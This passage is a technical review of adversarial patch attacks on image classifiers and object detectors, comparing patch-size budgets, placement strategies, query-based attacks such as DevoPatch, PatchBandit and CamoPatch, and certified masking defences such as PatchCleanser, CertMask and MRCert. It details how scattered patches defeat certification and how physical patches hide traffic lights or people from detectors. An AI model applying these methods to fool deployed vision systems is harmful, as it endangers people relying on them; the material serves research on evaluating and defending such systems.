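The random-place figures come from a separate test on ImageNet's validation images, so the columns aren't perfectly comparable, but the gap is far too large for this difference to explain. A "plate" patch of 10 × 10 pixels in the best place fooled the model on more images than one with 25 times the area in a random place. The paper describes the smaller patch as barely 2% of the image, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2%.

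The best-place figures need some caution because, with more than 10,000 attempts per image, a patch may succeed just by covering a crucial detail, such as a dog's eye, or by disturbing an image that the model barely classified correctly. The results include no control, such as a plain grey square tried at every position, to show how often this happens. The omission matters most for the 10-pixel patches, which are shrunken copies of a 50-pixel pattern and may have lost much of its adversarial detail. Kimhi and colleagues also chose these two patches because they did best out of ten in a preliminary test.

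Finding a good position without trying them all is difficult. Kimhi and colleagues used a separate model to outline objects and put the patch where it covered the most object. For the 50-pixel "plate" patch on ResNet-50, success rose from 39% to 46%, still far from 84%. Their summary reports an average gain of 8 percentage points over random placement, but their results for this patch average about 5 across six models. An earlier study, *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020), compared random positions with those that mattered most and least to the classifier. Using important positions gave a slight gain that was not statistically significant. Using the same placement rule to make and test the patch mattered more. A possible explanation for these results is that most images have good positions, but simple rules rarely find them.

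The success rate at the best placement applies to an attacker who has the image file and can query the model thousands of times. A sticker on a street sign stays in one place while cameras see it from changing positions, so its success rate is closer to an average over those views.

### Stating size for object detectors

The rule in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, which ties the patch's side l to the diagonal d of the person's bounding box, is l = c·d, with c = 0.2 for the standard patch. For a box of width w and height h, the patch's share of the box is

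l² / (w·h) = 0.04 × (w/h + h/w)

which is 8% for a square box and 13.3% for a box three times as tall as it is wide. Bayer and colleagues instead set the side to half the shorter side of the box, which gives 25% for the square box and 8.3% for the tall one. Neither rule is consistently more generous, so results under the two aren't comparable without knowing the shapes of the boxes. Other studies give the patch's side as a share of the image's width. In a frame of 1280 × 720 pixels, a square patch 30% as wide as the frame covers 16% of it.

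A modest change in c can decide whether a defence appears to work. In the study of adversarial clothes, the researchers tested Feature Norm Clipping, which caps the size of the detector's internal feature vectors. They measured average precision (AP), which is highest when a detector finds every object without false alarms. With c = 0.2, the defended detector's AP stayed above 53% even under an adaptive attack, while the undefended detector's fell to 37.3%. With c = 0.3, which gives the patch 2.25 times the area, the adaptive attack left the defended detector no better than the undefended one. The researchers kept the patch file at 300 × 300 pixels throughout, so the larger patch didn't give the attacker more values to optimise.

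*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that defences located larger patches more accurately but protected the detector less well against them. One plausible reason is that a large patch hides more of the person, and erasing the patch doesn't restore what it hid.

For the same reason, these studies need a control for occlusion. Bayer and colleagues replaced their adversarial patches with plain grey ones of the same size, which cut the AP of an ordinary detector from 0.59 to 0.52, and then measured the attack's effect from 0.52. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, in *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), used random noise as the control for printed patches on household objects and a picture of a person. They counted a result only if the detector's confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the noise than with the adversarial patch. A patch 7 cm wide cut the detector's confidence to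 0.17 for the person but left it at 0.86 for a tennis racket. It took an 11 cm patch to hide the racket. At 16 cm, the patch covered too much of the plant and the bottle for any result to count.

### Apparent size and distance

A flat patch of side S, facing a camera at distance Z, has a side of f × S / Z pixels in the image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a 40 cm patch is 80 pixels wide at 5 metres and 40 pixels wide at 10 metres, so doubling the distance cuts its pixel count to a quarter. The person wearing the patch shrinks by the same factor, so the patch's share of the bounding box stays the same. A budget relative to the box therefore holds at any distance, unlike one relative to the frame. Even with the same share of the box, a more distant patch has fewer pixels to carry its pattern and so shows less detail.

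*Fool the Stoplight* (2025) placed printed patches under a traffic light and photographed them outdoors. The 45 × 45 cm patch stopped hiding the red light from the detector as the distance grew, while the 60 and 75 cm patches worked about equally well at every distance tested. In a test of infrared patches against a pedestrian detector, the success rate fell to 77.25% when the camera moved from 4 to 6 metres, where a patch covers about 44% as many pixels as it does at 4 metres.

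Some benchmarks therefore fix the patch's physical size. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark for traffic signs, assigns each type of sign approximate real dimensions, because a budget such as 10% of the sign would allow stickers of very different sizes on different signs. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) scales patches with both the object and its distance, because a bus may need a larger patch than a pedestrian. *AdvScene* (2026) keeps the patch fixed and varies distance, viewing angle and surroundings to measure success over the range of views a camera would have.

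### Attacks that treat area as a cost

The attacks described so far have a fixed budget. An attacker can instead look for the smallest patch that works, which is called a minimum-norm attack. DevoPatch, introduced in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), does this with access only to the classifier's top label. It minimises the L0 norm, and so the patch's area, subject to the classifier giving the wrong label.

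An attacker who sees only the classifier's top label has almost no guidance on how to change individual pixels. DevoPatch therefore copies the patch's content from a real photograph of another class and searches only for the rectangle to copy. Two opposite corners define the rectangle, so the search covers four whole numbers. The attack starts with ten large rectangles that all fool the classifier. At each step it takes the smallest, shifts its corners by the difference between two of the others, and adds a random −1, 0 or 1 to each coordinate. The new rectangle replaces the largest of the ten if it is smaller and still fools the classifier.

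On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-152 classifier, the attack succeeded every time. When any wrong label counted as success, the average patch covered 10.0% of the image and the attack took about 1,350 queries. When the attacker had to produce a chosen label, the average patch covered 23.8% and the attack took about 1,260 queries. Patches were slightly larger on two newer types of model. For any wrong label and a chosen label respectively, they averaged 13.8% and 26.0% on a vision transformer, and 14.8% and 25.5% on MLP-Mixer.

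The 100% success rate follows largely from the design, since a rectangle that replaces nearly the whole picture with a photograph of the target class will correctly get the target label. Only the area is informative, and even at 23.8% a person might agree that some of these composites show the target object. The reported areas are also not the smallest possible, because a more exploratory setting reduced the average area needed to produce any wrong label from 10.0% to 6.9%, though it used about five times as many queries.

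Chen and colleagues also tried minimising the L1 and L2 norms instead of L0. On ResNet-152, the average patch covered 10.5% of the image with L1 and 11.2% with L2, compared with 10.0% with L0. They suggest that L1 and L2 steer the search towards places where the two photographs look alike, and that it gets stuck there. L0 had an advantage in this comparison because they judged the results by patch area, which is the quantity L0 minimises.

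The patch area an attacker needs depends on how much of the model's output the attacker can see. With access to output probabilities, Patch-RS fooled a ResNet 79.5% of the time with patches covering only 0.8% of the image. When Chen and colleagues gave the same attack only the top labels, converted into crude scores, it succeeded 55.4% of the time with patches covering 10% of the image.

PatchBandit, the attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026), begins with a small square patch and enlarges it only when progress stalls. It has access to the detector's labels, boxes and confidence scores. In each round it chooses a position using a running estimate of which kinds of place have worked so far, tries random variations of the patch's pixels there, and moves the pixels towards the variations that lowered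 the detector's confidence most. If the best result hasn't improved for a set number of rounds, the attack scales the patch up to the next size. It succeeds when the confidence score of the object that originally scored highest falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or below.

| Detector | Growing patch: success | Growing patch: median area | Fixed 80-pixel patch (3.7% of image): success | Fixed 160-pixel patch (14.8%): success |
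|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 48.2% | 71.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 66.2% | 79.6% |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 8.3% | 36.0% | 55.4% |

The growing patch beat even the large fixed patch on all three detectors. An ideal search over the large patch would do at least as well as one over any smaller patch that fits inside it, because the attacker could make the extra pixels match the picture underneath. The random search probably works poorly with the larger number of pixels, and growing the patch gives it a better starting point.

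Some of the paper's other figures conflict. The same results list a typical confidence drop of 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, which is impossible if 89.7% of attacks achieved a drop of 0.25. The median number of queries for YOLOv5 is 1,079 in one place and 49 in another, and for Faster R-CNN it is 177 and 8. The smaller numbers probably count rounds of about 22 queries each, since 1,079 = 22 × 49 + 1 and 177 = 22 × 8 + 1.

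### Plotting success against area

Let F(a) be the share of images on which an attack can fool the model with a patch of area a or less. A study with a fixed patch size reports F at one point. Studies of attacks that shrink the patch on every image, such as DevoPatch, report the average smallest area, which equals the area between the curve of F and the 100% line. The median smallest area is where the curve crosses 50%. If the attack fails on some images at every patch size, an average over only the successes leaves out the hardest images.

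None of these numbers determines the others. Suppose one attack needs exactly 10% of the image every time, while another needs 1% on half the images and 19% on the rest. Both average 10%, but with a budget of 2% the first never succeeds and the second succeeds on half the images. With a budget of 10%, the first always succeeds and the second still succeeds on only half.

Attack success can rise so steeply with patch size that the size chosen for a comparison matters a great deal. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tests patches on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The attack had only modest success with patches covering up to 1% of the image, but succeeded 77% of the time at 2% and 99% at 5%. Results from three random starting points also differed most between 2% and 3%, so a comparison of two defences in that range could depend on luck.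 A comparison at 10% might find no difference because every attack succeeds. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tests another attack on robot models with patches covering 2%, 4%, 8% and 10% of the view, and reports failure rates that rise with patch size for every model tested.

Kimhi and colleagues propose using such curves to find how small a patch can get before its success rate drops below a chosen threshold. The answer depends on how the patch is placed. In their results for the "plate" patch, covering 5% of the image with random placement does not reach 50% success, but covering 0.2% in the best location does.

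MohajerAnsari and colleagues plot cumulative success as their patch grows. At 80 pixels, versions of the attack had succeeded on roughly 43–50% of images with YOLOv5, 70–80% with Faster R-CNN and 40–42% with YOLOS. YOLOS nearly matches YOLOv5 at this size, although its final success rate is much lower. They also multiply median queries by median area to get a single measure of effort and size. The fixed 160-pixel patch has the lowest value in their main comparison on YOLOv5 because it needs about an eighth of the queries, even though it covers nearly twice the area and succeeds less often.

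## Guarantees that hold up to a stated patch size

A certified defence can prove, for a particular image, that the model gives the right answer under every patch a stated budget allows. Failed attacks can't prove this, because a better attack might still succeed. The budget is usually the area-only one described above, which allows a single square patch, up to a given side length, anywhere in the image. Researchers report the certified accuracy, which is the share of images in a labelled test set for which the proof succeeds. No attack within the budget can push accuracy on that test set below this figure.

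Most recent proofs rely on masking the patch. Blanking out a region that contains the whole patch removes the attacker's pixel values, whether they had moved by 1/255 or by the full range. The proof therefore needs a limit on the patch's size but no magnitude bound. A certificate for 32 × 32 patches also covers every camouflaged patch of that size.

### Covering a patch in an unknown place

Because the defender doesn't know where the patch is, *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) slides a blank square, called a mask, across the image and classifies the image once per mask position. Trying every position would take tens of thousands of model runs, so the mask moves in steps of s pixels, called the stride. The mask must be large enough that at least one of its positions covers the whole patch, wherever the patch is.

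The condition is easiest to derive along one axis, with pixels numbered from 0. A mask of side m at position 0 hides pixels 0 to m − 1, and the next mask starts at pixel s. The hardest patch to cover starts at pixel s − 1, one pixel too early for the second mask. If its side is p, it ends at pixel s + p − 2. The first mask hides all of it only if s + p − 2 ≤ m − 1, so the condition is

m ≥ p + s − 1

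A patch of side p can start at n − p + 1 pixels along each axis of an image of side n, and a mask of the minimum side length, m = p + s − 1, fully covers the patch at s of these positions. For k mask positions per axis, PatchCleanser therefore sets s to (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up.

For a 224-pixel image side, a 32-pixel patch and six mask positions per axis, the stride is (224 − 32 + 1)/6, rounded up to 33, and the mask side is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last moved back from 165 so that it ends at the edge of the image. Using the same starting points on both axes gives 36 masks, each of which hides about 8% of the image to cover a patch that occupies about 2%.

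An attacker can place a 40-pixel patch where none of these masks fully covers it. A patch starting at pixel 25 runs to pixel 64, but the first mask ends at pixel 63 and the second begins at pixel 33. Along one axis, 35 of the 185 possible starting points have this problem. In two dimensions, about 34% of positions do, and the attacker can choose any of them. The attack may still fail, because the masks remove most of the patch, but the proof no longer applies. A defender who expects 40-pixel patches can keep six mask positions per axis by using 70-pixel masks and a stride of 31.

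### From masked predictions to a proof

PatchCleanser first classifies the 36 masked copies. If they all get the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it checks the copies whose labels differ from the most common one, one at a time, by adding a second mask in each of the 36 positions in turn. If a copy's label never changes, PatchCleanser returns that label. If every copy it checks changes label at least once, it returns the most common label from the first round.

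Suppose a patch makes the classifier label most masked copies of a dog photograph "cat". The copy whose mask hides the patch is a clean photograph with a hole in it, so the classifier probably still labels it "dog", and a second mask is unlikely to change that. If a copy still shows the patch, one of the second masks will hide it and change the label back to "dog".

To certify an image, the procedure takes the clean version, applies every pair of masks (including the same mask twice) and checks that the classifier gives the true label each time. With 36 masks there are 666 distinct combinations. If the classifier passes them all, no patch within the size limit can lead PatchCleanser to a wrong answer:

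- If the first round is unanimous, the copy whose mask hides the patch has the correct label, so all the others do too.
- A wrong minority label can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label.
- If the most common label is wrong, the copy whose mask hides the patch is in the minority. It survives every second mask, so PatchCleanser returns the correct label before it reaches the fallback.

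The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier works, but it requires a clean image and its true label. Xiang and colleagues therefore use certified accuracy to estimate how robust a deployed system would be, and say they don't aim to guarantee the answer for individual real-world images.

### Certified accuracy in practice

PatchCleanser's best ImageNet results come from a vision transformer that is 84.8% accurate without a defence. With masks sized for a patch covering 2% of the image, its accuracy on clean images is 83.9% and its certified accuracy is 62.1%. Certified accuracy drops to 46.1% for a 64 × 64 patch and 20.5% for a 112 × 112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image.

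Certified accuracy differs greatly between classes. It is 100% for hamsters but only 4% for screens. Object size is part of the reason, since a patch can cover a small object completely. Certified accuracy also depends on how well the classifier tolerates blank areas. When Xiang and colleagues trained a ResNet on images with two random squares blanked out, its certified accuracy rose from 41.6% to 53.0% on ImageNet and from 39.4% to 78.8% on CIFAR-10.

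They also compared the guarantee with actual attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack with 100 steps at one random location left PatchCleanser with 77.2% accuracy. Doubling the steps and trying ten locations lowered this to 69.9%, while certified accuracy on the same images was 63.6%. A stronger attack might succeed on some of the images in the gap between 69.9% and 63.6%. Others may be robust without passing the certification check, because passing is sufficient for robustness but not necessary.

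The guarantee is slow to compute. PatchCleanser takes 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks, compared with 17 for the undefended classifier. Using only four masks cuts the time to 79 milliseconds, but each mask must then be 128 pixels wide, and certified accuracy falls from 62.2% to 44.3%.

Other defences guarantee only that they will detect an attack. Minority Reports, an earlier masking method, raises an alarm when its predictions on masked copies of an image disagree. With the same masks as PatchCleanser, it reached 74.3% certified accuracy for a 2% patch, but an attacker can force it to raise the alarm and withhold an answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) ran a real patch attack on several defences of this type. The gap between the share of images they certified and the share they defended against the attack was smaller on ImageNet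 than on a simpler set of traffic signs.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certification to photographs with several labels. It certifies precision (the share of returned labels that are right) at a given recall (the share of true labels found). With a 2% patch and 36 masks, certified precision was 95.4% at 25% recall and 22.7% at 75% recall. Precision at 75% recall rose to 26.4% when the analysis accounted for a patch being in only one place at a time.

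### Earlier certificates from small receptive fields

Before PatchCleanser, most certified defences required a classifier in which each internal feature depends on only a small window of the image, called its receptive field. A patch can corrupt only the features whose windows it overlaps. For example, if windows 17 pixels wide are spaced 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch overlaps at most (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 of them along each axis.

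PatchGuard (2021) combines image features so that a few corrupted ones can't decide the result. It takes only 44 milliseconds per image, but each feature covers a small window of the image and so carries little information. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet with a 2% patch, PatchGuard's best version had 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy, compared with 44.4% and 14.0% for Levine and Feizi's voting method. ScaleCert (2021) certifies detection only, using a sparse set of important neurons in the network's shallow layers.

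### CertMask's single round of masking

*CertMask* is designed to recover the correct label with only one round of masks. A mask of side M hides a patch of side p if the patch's centre lies within the mask's central square of side M − p. Placing these central squares edge to edge covers every patch position once. This is PatchCleanser's condition in continuous coordinates, which makes the stride one pixel shorter. CertMask then interleaves shifted copies of this grid of masks so that at least k masks hide the patch wherever it is. Most of the experiments use k = 6, with three overlapping masks along one axis and two along the other.

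If all the masked copies get the same label, CertMask returns it. If they disagree, it looks for a label that appears exactly k times, assuming these are the k copies without the patch. If no label does, it returns the most common one.

These are the reported accuracies of the two defences with a ViT:

| Data set and patch area | PatchCleanser: clean | PatchCleanser: certified | CertMask: clean | CertMask: certified |
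|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% | 84.1% | 77.6% |
| ImageNet, 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet, 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% | 84.5% | 74.0% |
| ImageNette (10 ImageNet classes), 1% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| ImageNette, 2% | 99.6% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| ImageNette, 3% | 99.5% | 95.3% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 99.0% | 94.3% | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% | 98.8% | 96.4% |

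CertMask's certified figures are higher throughout, but its proofs establish only that enough masks hide the patch. The voting rule can still pick the wrong label. In the 2% ImageNet setting, CertMask's formula gives 1,176 masks. Suppose six of them hide the patch and the classifier correctly labels those masked copies "dog". The attacker gets the classifier to label 1,169 of the other copies "cat", but it labels the remaining one "dog". "Dog" now appears seven times, so no label appears exactly six times, and CertMask returns "cat". PatchCleanser's second round rules out this kind of failure.

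CertMask's certified figures therefore don't guarantee a correct label, unlike PatchCleanser's. For 2% patches on ImageNet, its 75.5% is close to the 74.3% for detection with Minority Reports, as expected if the check covers only single masks. The results for large patches are also hard to reconcile. *CertMask* reports about 66.8% certified accuracy for a 130-pixel patch, which needs masks more than 130 pixels wide, but only 62% with 120-pixel masks.

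The claimed saving in computation is doubtful too, and *CertMask* gives no running times. CertMask runs the classifier once per mask, or 1,176 times in the 2% setting. PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of the number of masks, but it uses only 36 masks and never needs more than 666 distinct masked images. Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant of PatchCleanser whose number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of masks. In this variant, masks with conflicting labels eliminate each other in pairs, which takes at most about 70 runs. It has the same certified accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy.

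### When the size or shape is wrong

Overestimating the maximum patch size keeps the guarantee valid but lowers certified accuracy. If the real patch is 32 pixels wide and the defender prepares for one 64 pixels wide, with four times the area, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy drops from 62.1% to 46.1%. Clean accuracy barely changes. The guarantee does not hold if the real patch is larger than the estimate.

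The guarantee depends on the patch's shape as well as its area. A rectangle covering about 1% of a 224 × 224 image could be a 22 × 22 square or a strip two pixels high spanning the full width. Xiang and colleagues showed that six mask shapes, from 5 × 224 to 224 × 5, are enough to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image. Using all six, they certified 49.8% of 500 ImageNet photographs, compared with 68.2% when the patch had to be square.

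The guarantee covers an irregular patch if its width and height fit inside the assumed rectangle, but a small area doesn't ensure this. A staircase one pixel thick from corner to corner is a contiguous patch of 447 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, yet a mask would have to cover the entire image to hide it. The certified budget therefore limits the patch's width and height, although papers usually state it as a share of the image area.

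Defending against several patches requires several masks at once. For two patches, PatchCleanser applies masks in pairs so that at least one pair hides both patches, and the certificate has to check combinations of four masks. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two squares that each covered 1% of the image, and 63.2% against one square with the same total area. The method fails against two larger patches. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, report that two recent certified defences could not certify any image against two 48 × 48 patches, each covering 4.6% of the image.

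### Scattered patches and false certificates

*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the patch is a single block. Its attack spreads small pieces over the whole image and optimises them so that the wrong label persists when part of the image is hidden. It also has an L2 bound to keep the changes inconspicuous, but the paper doesn't give the bound's value.

The DorPatch paper tested its attack on ImageNet photographs that the undefended classifier had labelled correctly. When DorPatch could change 3% of the pixels, PatchCleanser's accuracy fell to between 10% and 11%, depending on the mask size. Its accuracy stayed between 86% and 91% under Karmon and colleagues' single-block attack with the same area. PatchCleanser gave a wrong label that also passed its certification check for between 38% and 50% of the images attacked with DorPatch. That share was 76% to 87%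 when DorPatch could change 12% of the pixels, and zero for the single-block attacks.

These results don't contradict PatchCleanser's theorem, which applies only if at least one mask covers every changed pixel. No mask can do this when the attack's pieces are spread across the image, so every masked copy still contains some of them and the theorem doesn't apply. The L2 bound isn't the reason, since the theorem allows changed pixels to take any value.

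The false certificates also depend on using the check differently. PatchCleanser's certificate compares predictions on a clean image with the true label. He et al. applied the check to the attacked image and used the model's own prediction in place of the true label. Passing then shows that the prediction is stable under masking and that no additional small block would change it, but not that the prediction is right.

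If the clean image passes the check, a patch within the assumed size can't produce a false certificate of this kind. Zhou and colleagues prove this from the covering condition, which ensures that one mask hides the patch. The copy with that mask gets the original label, so the masked copies can't all agree on a wrong one.

However, breaking the covering condition isn't enough to defeat the defence. RP2, an older attack that also uses scattered stickers, left PatchCleanser with 56% to 63% accuracy at the same 3% area, and under 1% of RP2's images got a false certificate. RP2's patches tend to stop working when a mask hides part of them. When He and colleagues removed the step that makes DorPatch resistant to masking, PatchCleanser's accuracy went back up to at least 86.7%.

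Using pairs of masks helped little, raising accuracy from 10.2% to 16.3% in a test with only one round of masking. He et al. did not test the full two rounds, which they estimated would take about 198,000 model runs per image. The pieces in DorPatch are at least 7 × 7 pixels, so about 30 of them fit in 3% of the image. If the pieces are well spread, a pair of masks can hide only a small share of them.

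*MRCert* is a later attempt to certify images that may already contain a patch. It looks for a mask that could be covering the patch, then checks that the label stays the same when up to three more masks cover other parts of the image. The extra masks allow for a second patch, so the certificate has to hold for the attacked image as well as the clean one. It guarantees that the returned label matches the model's prediction on the clean image, though that prediction may be wrong.

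Zhou and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet photographs, each with a patch from a real attack. Among the images where the attack fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned and certified the correct label for 35.1% with 16-pixel patches and 24.8% with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them. The stricter check lowers certified accuracy on clean images, where MRCert reached 39.5% for 32-pixel patches and PatchCURE reached 53.4%.

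MRCert still assumes that its input is either clean or contains one square patch within the stated size. An image attacked with DorPatch meets neither condition, and if the classifier still predicted the wrong label under the additional masks, MRCert would certify that label too.

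## Minimising the pixel difference from the covered area

Applying a patch p to an image x through a mask m changes the image by m·(p − x), so the perturbation is small when the patch nearly matches the pixels it covers, however large the patch is. A fixed-budget attack can make such a camouflaged patch by changing each value inside the mask by at most ε. A minimum-norm attack instead limits only the patch's area and searches for the patch closest to the original pixels that still fools the model.

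### A fixed bound inside the mask

Under a fixed bound, the attack clips each value in the patch to within ε of the original after every step. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, measured how much this costs the attacker. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with DeiT-S, a vision transformer, which divides a 224 × 224 image into 196 tiles of 16 × 16 pixels. The attack could change up to four whole tiles and chose those with the most influence on the model. The models' accuracy on 2,500 ImageNet photographs was:

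| Largest change allowed | ResNet-50, one tile | DeiT-S, one tile | ResNet-50, four tiles | DeiT-S, four tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 51.2% | 66.8% | 15.0% | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 43.7% | 60.6% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| 32/255 | 35.2% | 45.8% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 128/255 | 24.6% | 14.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| No limit | 24.0% | 6.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Which model looks more robust depends on the bound. DeiT-S does better than ResNet-50 against one tile at 32/255 or below, but worse at 128/255 or above. Four tiles at 8/255 hurt ResNet-50 more than one tile with no limit does, whereas the single unlimited tile is far worse for DeiT-S.

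Removing the limit on four tiles raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.4% to 1.0%. A perfect attack could not do worse without the limit, so the unlimited search, at least, missed some patches that work.

Fu and colleagues also tried an L2 bound shared by all the tiles. With a bound of 0.5, ResNet-50's accuracy was 49.8% when the attack used one tile and 22.8% when it spread the same budget over four. An attacker with a small L2 budget therefore gains from a larger, fainter patch, which an area limit rules out.

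### A penalty instead of a bound

An attack can also discourage large changes without forbidding them. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, describe their perturbations as kept within a tiny bound, but their method sets no value of ε. It uses Grad-CAM, a technique that maps which parts of an image raised the classifier's score for a label. The attack keeps the region where this map exceeds a threshold and turns it into a soft mask M, whose entries are larger where the pixels contributed more. It then maximises

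−log(S) / T + β / ‖M·δ‖₂

where S is the probability of the correct label, and T and β are constants (typically 0.1 and 1). The first term grows as the classifier loses confidence in the correct label. The second term grows as the perturbation shrinks, so it rewards small changes.

That second term is an odd way to limit a perturbation. It is infinite when nothing changes, so taken literally the best solution is the original image. Its effect also weakens as the perturbation grows, when a limit would matter most. The soft mask is probably much of the reason the perturbation stays small. The algorithm multiplies the perturbation by the mask at every step, and the mask's entries are tiny because they add up to 1 over tens of thousands of pixels.

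On ImageNet photographs and the VGG-19 classifier, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with an average L2 norm of 1.33 and an L-infinity norm of 0.08, or about 20/255. Brown and colleagues' patch had an L2 norm of 70.6 in the same comparison, and Karmon and colleagues' had 73.5. Both patches had an L-infinity norm of 1.

The fainter attack needed far more area. It changed 98,431 colour values on average, compared with 14,700 and 7,500 for the two visible patches. The same comparison lists 200,256 changed values for Carlini and Wagner's whole-image attack, more than a 224 × 224 image contains, so the images must have been larger and the fainter attack changed at most about half of their values. That is still closer to whole-image noise with one region left out than to a sticker. Its L1 norm was lower than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, at 168 against 299, but its L2 norm was no lower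 than their 1.13.

Some entries for other attacks in this comparison are impossible. One attack is listed as changing 447 values by at most 1 each, which would give an L1 norm of at most 447, but its listed norm is 75,375. The evidence for invisibility is also thin. Qian and colleagues relied on the norms, example pictures and SSIM, a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. Their attack scored 0.99, but Karmon and colleagues' glaring patch scored 0.96, slightly above the 0.95 of Carlini and Wagner's faint noise. A small patch barely lowers the SSIM of a whole image, however conspicuous the patch is.

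### The CamoPatch objective

CamoPatch is a minimum-norm attack for an attacker who can see only the classifier's output probabilities. Williams and Li (2023), in *CamoPatch*, limit the area to a square of fixed size and minimise its distance from what it covers. In the notation used so far, the attack looks for a patch p and a mask m that

- minimise ‖m·(p − x)‖₂
- subject to m marking one square of k pixels, the classifier giving a wrong label, and every value of p lying between 0 and 1.

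The paper writes the pixel limit k as ϵ and sets it to 1,600, which gives a 40 × 40 patch. This ϵ bounds L0 and does not limit how much any pixel value changes.

The attack tests for a wrong label using the margin loss, the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. This loss is negative exactly when the classifier is wrong. For targeted attacks, the paper replaces the margin loss with cross-entropy but still requires a negative value. Cross-entropy can't be negative, so a working program has to check the predicted label instead.

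### How CamoPatch searches

A 40 × 40 colour patch has 4,800 values, which is a lot to adjust by trial and error. CamoPatch instead builds the patch from 100 overlapping, semi-transparent circles on a black square, a technique from computer art. Each circle has seven parameters: two for its centre, one for radius, three for colour and one for transparency. This reduces the search to 700 numbers, and the circles can still blend into almost any colour.

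The search begins with random circles at a random position. It then repeats two kinds of update, each requiring one query to the classifier.

Four updates out of five change the circles. The attack adds random amounts from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the circles' properties, then compares the new patch with the current one. If only one patch fools the classifier, the attack keeps that one. If both do, it keeps the one with the smaller L2 distance from the covered area. This scheme, with one parent and one offspring per round, is called a (1+1) evolution strategy.

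Every fifth update tries the patch at a new random position. If the patch works in both places, the attack again keeps the position with the smaller distance, so the patch tends to end up where the background is easy to match. Otherwise the attack uses simulated annealing, which always accepts a move that lowers the loss and sometimes accepts one that raises it. The probability of accepting an increase of d at query number q is exp(−d·q/300). An increase of 0.5 has an 85% chance of acceptance at query 100, 19% at query 1,000 and almost none by query 5,000. The patch can therefore leave a mediocre position early in the search, whereas a purely greedy search would keep it there.

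In slides about the method, Williams and Li describe the result as two stages, in which the attack first finds a position and pattern that cause the error, and the circles then come to resemble the picture underneath. The distance is not weighted for texture, so a change of a given size adds the same amount to the distance on smooth sky as on gravel.

### The comparison with Patch-RS

Williams and Li tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifiers had labelled correctly, with 40 × 40 patches and 10,000 queries per image. They ran each attack ten times. The main rival was Patch-RS, the random-search attack from *Sparse-RS*. They also adapted Patch-RS to reduce its L2 distance once it had found a working patch. The adaptation left its success rate unchanged, so the two versions share an accuracy column here:

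| Classifier | CamoPatch: accuracy | CamoPatch: distance | Patch-RS: accuracy | Patch-RS: distance | Adapted Patch-RS: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 9.7% | 0.09 | 6.8% | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 10.0% | 0.08 | 15.9% | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 8.0% | 0.09 | 19.0% | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| BagNet-9 with PatchGuard | 3.2% | 0.07 | 5.8% | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 6.0% | 0.15 | 12.0% | 0.74 | 0.41 |
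| WideResNet-50-2, adversarially trained | 13.0% | 0.14 | 14.4% | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The paper lists these accuracies beside each model's ordinary accuracy, such as 76.1% for ResNet-50. But the test used only images that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy fell from 100% to 10.0%. This matches the 90% success rate the paper reports elsewhere.

CamoPatch succeeded on more images than Patch-RS against five of the six models while staying much closer to the original pixels. Against VGG-16, Patch-RS succeeded on slightly more images, but the difference was not statistically significant.

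The adapted Patch-RS could not closely match the covered area because it has only eight colours, with each red, green and blue value set to 0 or 1. On a mid-grey wall, every value in its patch is off by 0.5 regardless of colour. Part of CamoPatch's advantage in distance therefore comes from its full palette, and the comparison doesn't show how much circles or annealing contribute.

The Adv-watermark attack came closer in distance, at 0.16 on ResNet-50, but left the model with 35% accuracy. LOAP, which optimises a patch's content and location, did worse still, at 48%. LOAP normally uses the model's gradient, but here it had to estimate it from queries. In *Sparse-RS*, the gradient version fooled VGG on 98.3% of images with a patch a quarter of the size. The comparison therefore ranks attacks under limited access and gives little indication of how faint a patch could be if the attacker had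 full access to the model.

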